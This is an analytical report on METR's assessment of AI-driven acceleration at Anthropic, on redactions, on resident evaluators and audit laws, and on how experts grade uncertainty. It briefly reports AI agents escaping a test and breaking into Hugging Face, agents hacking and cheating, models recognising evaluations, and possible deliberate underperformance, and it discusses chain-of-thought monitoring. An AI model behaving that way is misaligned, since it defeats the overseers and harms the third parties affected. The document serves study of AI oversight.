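Suppose a company's models used to gain one point a month on some index. On one account, they have gained two points a month since October. On the other, they still gain one point a month but jumped by six points in April. Both accounts give a total gain of 12 points by the end of April, so scores up to then are not enough to tell which is right. By the following October, the first gives a total gain of 24 points and the second gives 18. The most recent models are therefore the most useful for telling a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

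METR had non-public scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. The company had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller public model. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 times.

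That increase is small compared with the confidence interval. More importantly, thezvi thinks the data no longer fit a single jump. But the evidence for this comes from a few models from one company, scored on the company's own index, and nobody outside can run those models to check the scores. The later study by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so it cannot replace the missing data on unreleased ones.

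### How much of the increase AI caused

Benchmark scores can show that progress has sped up. To show that AI caused the speedup, METR also needed to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that leaves other explanations besides AI, such as more staff, better data or a run of good ideas. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. By October 2026, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

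If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the additional help from AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, not twice as fast. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without that help the pace would have been 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

However, Anthropic's comparison in August was with research done without AI, and its staff were already using AI before October 2025. Suppose AI already accounted for a fifth of the earlier pace. Without any AI, the current pace would be the other 0.8 plus the 0.2 from other causes, or 1. In that case AI has exactly doubled it. (The example assumes that the contributions simply add up, which they may not.)

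The September statement and METR's estimate can therefore both be correct. Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace depends partly on how much AI was helping a year earlier. It also depends on the date, because METR's estimate is for October and AI's contribution was growing.

### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5.

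METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because making employees faster does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. If staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the rest, making staff six times as fast would make the whole process about 1.8 times as fast. Making them 12 times as fast would make it only about twice as fast. Reported productivity could therefore double while the company's overall pace barely changed.

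The polls may also be wrong. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR suspected that its staff were thinking of its earlier findings on how far people misjudge these gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned a much smaller claim. The post takes fourfold productivity to mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

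Records of code are more objective than polls but have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone made a researcher more than twice as productive in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed. His result also concerns individual researchers, so, like the polls, it is hard to use as a measure of how fast the company's models improve.

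METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with a considerably smaller effect.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, even if Anthropic redacted the reasons for them. These terms were better than those of the October review of the misalignment rating, which Anthropic had the right to veto.

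Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that the table and the notes in its text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Such a table helps readers see which conclusions have public support and which depend on redacted evidence. But METR could not always describe a gap clearly without revealing something Anthropic had asked it to remove.

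METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. It said that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to interpret it as a whole. thezvi took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than the part it could share, which relied mostly on benchmark scores. That may be so, but the undisclosed evidence, as METR describes it, is not proof.

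METR's finding on bottlenecks shows how a cautious claim can be repeated without its caveats when the evidence is missing. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, because its understanding of these limits had changed several times as it received more detail. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Near the top of his post, he summarised the finding as "There are no clear bottlenecks in the way". With the full analysis, readers could judge how thoroughly METR had looked and what had changed its understanding.

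### The investigator's confidence and the reader's

Deeper access can make an investigator much more confident but raise readers' confidence less, because readers also have to decide how far to trust the investigator.

Suppose METR and a reader both initially think there is a 50% chance that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR examines evidence that would lead a sound investigation to the right answer 90% of the time, concludes that AI did cause most of it, and is now 90% confident. The reader sees only the conclusion, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the investigation was flawed in a way that would have produced this conclusion whatever the truth. The data might have been unrepresentative, or the two Anthropic researchers might have misunderstood it. The reader would then expect METR to reach this conclusion 93% of the time if it is true and 37% of the time if it is false, so METR's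 conclusion raises the reader's confidence from 50% to only about 72%.

In symbols, if a sound investigation has an error rate of *e* and the reader puts the chance of an unsound one at *u*, a reader who starts at 50% ends up at

[1 − *e*(1 − *u*)] / (1 + *u*).

If Anthropic gave METR perfect evidence, *e* would be zero and METR would be certain, but the reader's confidence would rise only to 77%. If Anthropic instead let the reader examine the original, imperfect evidence, and the reader found the investigation sound, *u* would fall to zero and the reader's confidence would reach 90%, the same as METR's. In this example, publishing the existing evidence raises the reader's confidence more than giving METR better evidence does.

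If a second team with the same access reached the same conclusion, and its mistakes were independent of METR's, the reader's confidence would rise to about 86%. The gain would be smaller in practice because both teams would be studying the same company's data, and smaller still if the same two Anthropic researchers guided both.

These numbers are invented, and readers who know METR's record may put *u* well below 30%. METR had publicly rejected much of Anthropic's evidence that spring. That is a good reason to trust its honesty, but a weaker reason to trust its reading of ambiguous data, which METR itself was unsure about.

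### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the executive responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the information was commercially sensitive, and that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

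The argument about other developers is serious, because if a training method made Anthropic's models improve much faster, publishing it could speed up the whole industry. The argument applies less well to estimates of the pace of progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. A detailed estimate might show rivals which area of research had paid off, but it would not tell them how to copy the result.

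Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the redactions it justified on safety grounds. It was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and it would want to hide its best methods from competitors even if those methods posed no danger. Outsiders can't tell which passages it would have released if safety had been the only concern.

thezvi wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of having the investigation at all. He also argued that Congress should see the full version, and endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic. Showing the evidence to a small group under confidentiality would answer much of McCandlish's concern, since rival developers would not see it. Congress would still need people who could interpret the data, and some of the best qualified work for AI companies. McCandlish himself pointed to the resident evaluators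 that Anthropic had promised to admit, a separate arrangement, as a way to give outsiders a clearer picture.

### A low risk and a threshold possibly crossed

On the same day, METR published its review of the August rating. METR had read the public Risk Report and a private version, and could compare them with the data from its investigation. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. KSL quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

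These conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. "Plausible" is also much weaker than a finding that the models had crossed the threshold. METR's estimate that the pace had doubled was for October, three months later, and its range included figures as low as 1.3. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

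In the spring, METR accepted Anthropic's rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. This time METR had extensive internal data to draw on, and it disputed Anthropic's description of the facts. Someone who read only the August document could not have discovered that it understated the acceleration, because some of the relevant evidence was in the private version and other internal records.

McCandlish said that Anthropic would soon, in the coming weeks, publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. To resolve the disagreement about the threshold, Anthropic would need to state which past pace of research it is using for comparison, the date of that baseline, and how much AI was already contributing to research at the time. The analysis would be a self-assessment, but it could include some of the evidence that METR had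 to leave out.

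## Resident evaluators and laws that require audits

METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's research data on a single investigation of a fixed question. On 12 September 2026, during that investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise the same day. The companies call these people embedded evaluators, and the nearest precedent is the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

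A company that invites evaluators can choose them and set the terms of their work. A law can require an outside check whether or not the company wants one, but the laws passed or proposed so far often require the outsider to answer only a narrower question.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers Anthropic plans.

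| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named in CNA's account |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

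SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. For now, Anthropic can block publication of an unfavourable first-tier review, so a run of favourable ones would prove little. If Anthropic publicly listed every review it commissions, readers could at least see when one had not been published.

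The terms of METR's eleven-week investigation were close to the second tier, except that Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

### What METR's resident team can see and say

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

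The exception for architecture matters most for judging risk. Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the model has to write down its reasoning, which depends partly on its design. A team that cannot see the design has to test for hidden reasoning from the outside or rely on Anthropic's account. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with other developers, but that it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, when the stakes justify it.

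The exception for customer data has a more obvious justification, privacy, but it still makes it harder for the team to check how well safeguards work against real misuse.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged material and architecture among the grounds for redaction. Other accounts list the same three subjects as limits on access.

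How much these terms improve on earlier ones will depend on exactly which categories of information can be redacted. Anthropic's post lists details about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. If a redaction category covered all such details, METR could again lose much of its best public evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating. But METR could now say that it considered the redaction unjustified, so readers would learn more than they would from the redaction alone.

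The terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Timely publication matters because a finding about a model is much less useful if it appears after the company has replaced the model.

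According to Clubic, even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic cannot see the work of METR's resident team. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people to spot mistakes in the team's reasoning, a problem METR had already encountered in its four-company assessment.

### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator can have excellent access and still have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic's post lists independence as a separate requirement from access, and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

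Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture fits that requirement poorly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 18 September, says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out this contradiction. Anthropic proposed pooled or state funding in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, but no such system exists yet.

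Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with the firm, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and access to Anthropic's coding tool for tens of thousands of Accenture developers. If Accenture found that Claude was dangerous, it could lose consulting sales as well as the evaluation contract. iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude* notes that Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier, so evaluating OpenAI's models would create the same conflict of interest.

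Accenture's size may weaken this incentive. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would be roughly 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of about $70 billion. A firm of this size also has a reputation to protect with its other clients. The incentive may be stronger inside Faculty, where individual managers and teams could depend heavily on the contract.

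On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the letter's minimum conditions. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have any other significant commercial business with it, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

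Accenture meets the ownership condition but, on any ordinary reading, fails the condition on other business. Nothing public suggests that its pay depends on its findings, but a contract can put pressure on an evaluator's findings without mentioning them. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would raise its chance of losing next year's contract from 10% to 40%. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $3 million.

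METR uses its own funds, but critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's conditions, as reported, do not cover such personal ties. Disclosing these ties would help readers judge them, but the field is small, and almost every qualified evaluator has worked or studied with someone at a frontier company.

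Even an evaluator who takes no money from the developer depends on the developer's invitation. CNA reports that some experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers, and pooled funding alone would not end that practice. A fund could also assign evaluators to companies, as researchers did with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted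 less. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much central payment alone achieved. Emissions readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about a model's goals.

### Can six people examine a frontier developer?

In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the access but argues that six people with employee-level access would also face as many documents as an employee does, and would spend most of their time keeping up. He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the capability of the models.

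Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents, and its filter flagged 9.2 million of them. If six evaluators each spent 1,800 hours a year reading one transcript a minute, they would read 648,000 in a year, or about 0.13% of the total and 7% of the number flagged. Any team of this size has to use automated searches, and if those searches rely on Claude, the evaluators are relying on a model they are there to examine.

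A small team can still detect common problems. If staff skip a required check in one case out of 20, a random sample of 59 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one skipped check. But random reading is almost useless for finding a single serious incident among hundreds of millions of transcripts. Six residents could therefore provide good evidence about a company's routine practices, but much weaker evidence that no serious incident has occurred. They can also follow up tips from employees, which visiting testers rarely get.

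Krell criticizes Anthropic's comparison with banks, pointing out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. The two men's comments are compatible, but both work in the security testing industry, so neither is disinterested.

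Bank examiners and METR also have different powers when they find a problem. American bank examiners work for a public authority and can lead it to order a bank to change its practices, but the law keeps most of their findings confidential. METR can publish its findings but cannot order changes. A legal power to intervene does not guarantee that anyone will use it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

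Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A resident evaluator's judgement may draw on hundreds of conversations and documents that nobody else can see, so another scientist could not repeat it. Hugging Face is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic.

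### OpenAI's pledge and three dismissals

OpenAI has done less in public to carry out its promise. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and published the results on 22 October. The test gave outsiders unusually direct evidence, but it lasted only three weeks and covered one system. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a resident team or terms for such a team's access and publication.

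Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not elaborate, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the alleged breach involved sharing confidential information with an outside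 safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond this.

Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation and said talking to them was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

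Outsiders cannot settle this dispute with the public evidence. The accounts also overlap, because an employee talking to an evaluator could break a confidentiality rule, and could do so in good faith if the rule was unclear. OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold details about former staff, but the vagueness leaves current staff unsure what would get them dismissed.

That uncertainty can weaken an evaluation even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Suppose three employees know about a hidden problem and an evaluator interviews all of them. If each has a 50% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator has about an 88% chance of hearing of it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to about 27%, even though the evaluator has the same formal access.

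In their letter to OpenAI, the three asked the company to keep its promise on resident evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi, who is critical of the company, argues that OpenAI would have said this whatever it intended, so good written rules would be an early test of its sincerity. METR's October publication about OpenAI's monitoring shows that the firings did not stop all cooperation, although the two organisations may have agreed on that project before the firings.

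### Checking the risk or checking the rules

A law can require auditors to assess whether a developer's models are too dangerous or whether the developer has followed its own safety policy, and a developer can pass one assessment but fail the other.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to delay any model that solves more than 80% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 70%, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor confirms the score from the company's records and reports that the company followed its rules. A risk auditor gives the model better tools, sees it solve 95% of the tasks, and concludes that the release was unsafe. Both auditors did their jobs correctly. A company can also break its rules without making anyone less safe, for example by finishing a promised assessment two weeks late.

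In its November review of Anthropic, METR accepted the low risk rating but thought the company might have crossed its own warning threshold.

Compliance is usually easier to audit than risk. A compliance auditor compares records with a written promise, and two competent auditors should often reach the same answer. Risk audits depend on a science that AISI considers too immature to certify any system as safe. A compliance audit can also uncover serious failures, such as a safeguard that a company promised but did not run.

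Its weakness is that the company writes the rules. If a framework contains 20 commitments and the company breaks two, it has kept 90% of them. If it then deletes those two from the next edition, it can report 100% compliance without changing anything it does. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored also said little about how much risk the company would tolerate, and an auditor can't find that a company exceeded a limit its framework doesn't set.

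### What laws and proposals require

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, to evaluate those models and reduce the risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act does not require an outside evaluator, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes that commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, while Meta declined to.

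Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own testing. The evaluators check part of the risk itself, but the developer still decides whether the overall risk is acceptable. A developer does not need outside tests if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already gone through assessment, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

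In the second case, the developer has to consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible because it treats a missing check as a reason for lower confidence. However, the Code does not specify how much the uncertainty should count, and the developer makes the decision. Full assessments go to the European Commission's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

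The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. It can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Its evaluations can thus address both kinds of question, and the developer doesn't choose the experts. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR has no comparable power at Anthropic, but the Commission's power to investigate provides assurance about a particular model only when the Commission uses it.

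In the United States, states have moved first. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026) records lawmakers' view that recent hacking and cheating by AI agents should serve as a "warning shot". Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The auditor will check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, not whether that framework keeps risk low enough. Annual audits are also infrequent for this industry, since Anthropic published four misalignment ratings for successive models in less than a year.

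California's legislature considered two bills in its 2025–26 session that focused on auditors. Both were amended, so their early texts show possible designs, not settled law. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. Each private body, rather than the developer, would have set the rules for reducing risk and then checked that developers complied. Developers could have sought out the most lenient certifier, as some borrowers once did with credit ratings, so the reliability of certification would have depended heavily on how strictly the state supervised the approved bodies.

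AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with standards of conduct and a way to report misconduct. It would not have required audits, and the law or contract behind each audit would have determined whether a registered auditor checked risk or compliance. A register could exclude some bad auditors and make conflicts of interest easier to find, which would have been useful for an audit law like Illinois's.

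An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A company could then fail even if it had met all its commitments. The article predicts that the bill would create a market for verification, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That would help with the shortage of evaluators, provided the companies being evaluated did not decide which evaluators got business.

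Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which has no legal force. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its emphasis on internal controls suggests an audit of how a company manages risk, which is closer to a compliance check than to a direct measurement of danger. Anthropic's post describes a pledge to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", so a company could perhaps satisfy it with either kind of check.

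| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Gap it could close | Gap it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier | One part of the risk | Lack of specialist review | Anthropic can block publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | Depends on the project | The company's veto over findings | Less access than an employee has |
| Anthropic's third tier | Risk, incidents and practices | Evidence that only insiders could see | Redacted evidence, architecture, and too few people to search everything |
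| OpenAI's pledge | No public terms found | The same, if the terms are similar | Whether staff feel free to talk |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk, by testing models | Reliance on the developer's own tests | Two exceptions, and limited public reporting |
| European Commission's powers | Risk or compliance | A developer's refusal to cooperate | Models that the Commission does not investigate |
| Illinois audits | Compliance with the developer's rules | Broken promises | Weak promises |
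| SB 813, as introduced | Compliance with a private body's plan | Rules written by the developer | Lenient certifiers |
| AB 1405 | Depends on the audit | Unknown or unsuitable auditors | No duty to have an audit |
| White House accord | Probably internal controls | The lack of any outside check at a signatory | No legal penalty for ignoring it |

The EU comes closest to combining a check of risk with the power to act on it, while Anthropic's third tier offers more continuous access and a clearer right to tell the public. A law could combine these strengths by giving resident evaluators a legal right of entry, paying them from a common fund and letting a regulator act on what they find. The evaluators would still need tests that can detect the danger, because even an independent resident will learn little from the developer's saturated benchmarks.

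## How to report a risk rating when the evidence is weak

The EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to decide how a missing outside check should affect a risk rating. Climate scientists, medical reviewers and intelligence analysts have dealt with similar problems for decades. All three grade the strength of their evidence separately from what they think it shows.

| Field | How experts state a finding | Grades of confidence | What can lower the grade |
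|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science | Seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%) | Very low, low, medium, high, very high | Limited or inconsistent evidence, or disagreement |
| Medicine | Size of a treatment's effect, with a 95% confidence interval | Very low, low, moderate, high | Risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness, publication bias |
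| US intelligence | Seven likelihood bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%) | Low, moderate, high | Few or poor sources, weak logic, or poor understanding of the topic |
| UK intelligence | Seven likelihood bands, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% or more) | Low, moderate, high | Weak information, weak analysis, or a complex or fast-changing subject |

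### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, confidence and likelihood, to keep the panel's many authors consistent. Authors grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine these into a level of confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Confidence is not a probability, so "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance of being right.

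Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then omit the confidence level. When the evidence is weaker, they give only a confidence level or a description such as "limited evidence, high agreement". They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change contains a good example. It says that the proportion of tropical cyclones reaching the strongest categories had likely increased over the previous four decades. It expresses low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of tropical cyclones, and gives no probability for one. A reader can tell that the second statement reflects poor evidence and does not mean the number stayed the same.

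An AI developer that followed these rules could not call a risk "very low" on weak evidence, because "very low" is a claim about probability. It could report only something like "limited evidence, medium agreement". That would be honest, but it would leave a regulator who was about to decide on a release without an estimate of the risk. The IPCC's likelihood terms are also too coarse for catastrophes. Risks of 0.9% and 0.001% are both "exceptionally unlikely", although one is 900 times the other.

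### Medicine

Medical reviewers using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) start randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low certainty, then look for reasons to lower the grade. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 2* how to judge imprecision, one of the five reasons in the table. Reviewers choose a threshold that matters to patients and lower the grade if the confidence interval crosses it.

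In their example, a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia caught outside hospital estimated that the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers think a treatment has to prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000 to be worthwhile, they lower the certainty of an important benefit by one level, because the interval includes smaller benefits. If the evidence has no other faults, they report with moderate certainty that corticosteroids "likely" reduce deaths by an important amount. If they set the threshold at 5 deaths instead, the whole interval is above it and the certainty stays high. Two teams can therefore give the same trials different grades because they set different thresholds for an important benefit.

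AI evaluators could use this test directly. METR's interval for the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was wide, but all of it was well below METR's cautious limit of 20 hours, so a GRADE reviewer would not lower the certainty for imprecision. The reviewer would probably lower it for indirectness, which means the evidence comes from a different situation from the one that matters. METR used software tasks to judge the danger of automated AI research.

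Indirectness is a growing problem for tests of a model's behaviour. Girit, Hariharan and Shor studied 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake (summarised in METR's *Notes*, November 2026). Good behaviour in such a test is only indirect evidence of good behaviour with real users.

Publication bias also has an AI equivalent, because developers choose which results to publish. *Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises suspicion when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, which describes much of the evidence in system cards. However, AI evaluators have not agreed on starting grades for benchmarks, staff surveys or red-team exercises, and choosing them would be the hardest part of adapting GRADE.

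### Intelligence

American intelligence analysts follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Analysts state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their judgement.

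In August 2021, the agencies published a summary of their views on the origins of Covid-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council assessed "with low confidence" that natural exposure to an infected animal was "most likely" the cause of the first human infection. Another agency assessed with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was the most likely cause. Both statements appear to break the rule against mixing the two scales, but they are still much more informative than a majority verdict would have been, because readers can see that the larger group was less sure of its answer.

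British intelligence analysts use a Probability Yardstick for likelihood and an Analytical Confidence Rating for the soundness of the judgement, according to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The confidence rating also indicates how easily the judgement could change. Alongside the rating, analysts explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. Under the common standards of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts should identify what further intelligence would make them more or less certain. An AI evaluator could similarly write that two weeks of access to a model's chain of thought would probably show whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

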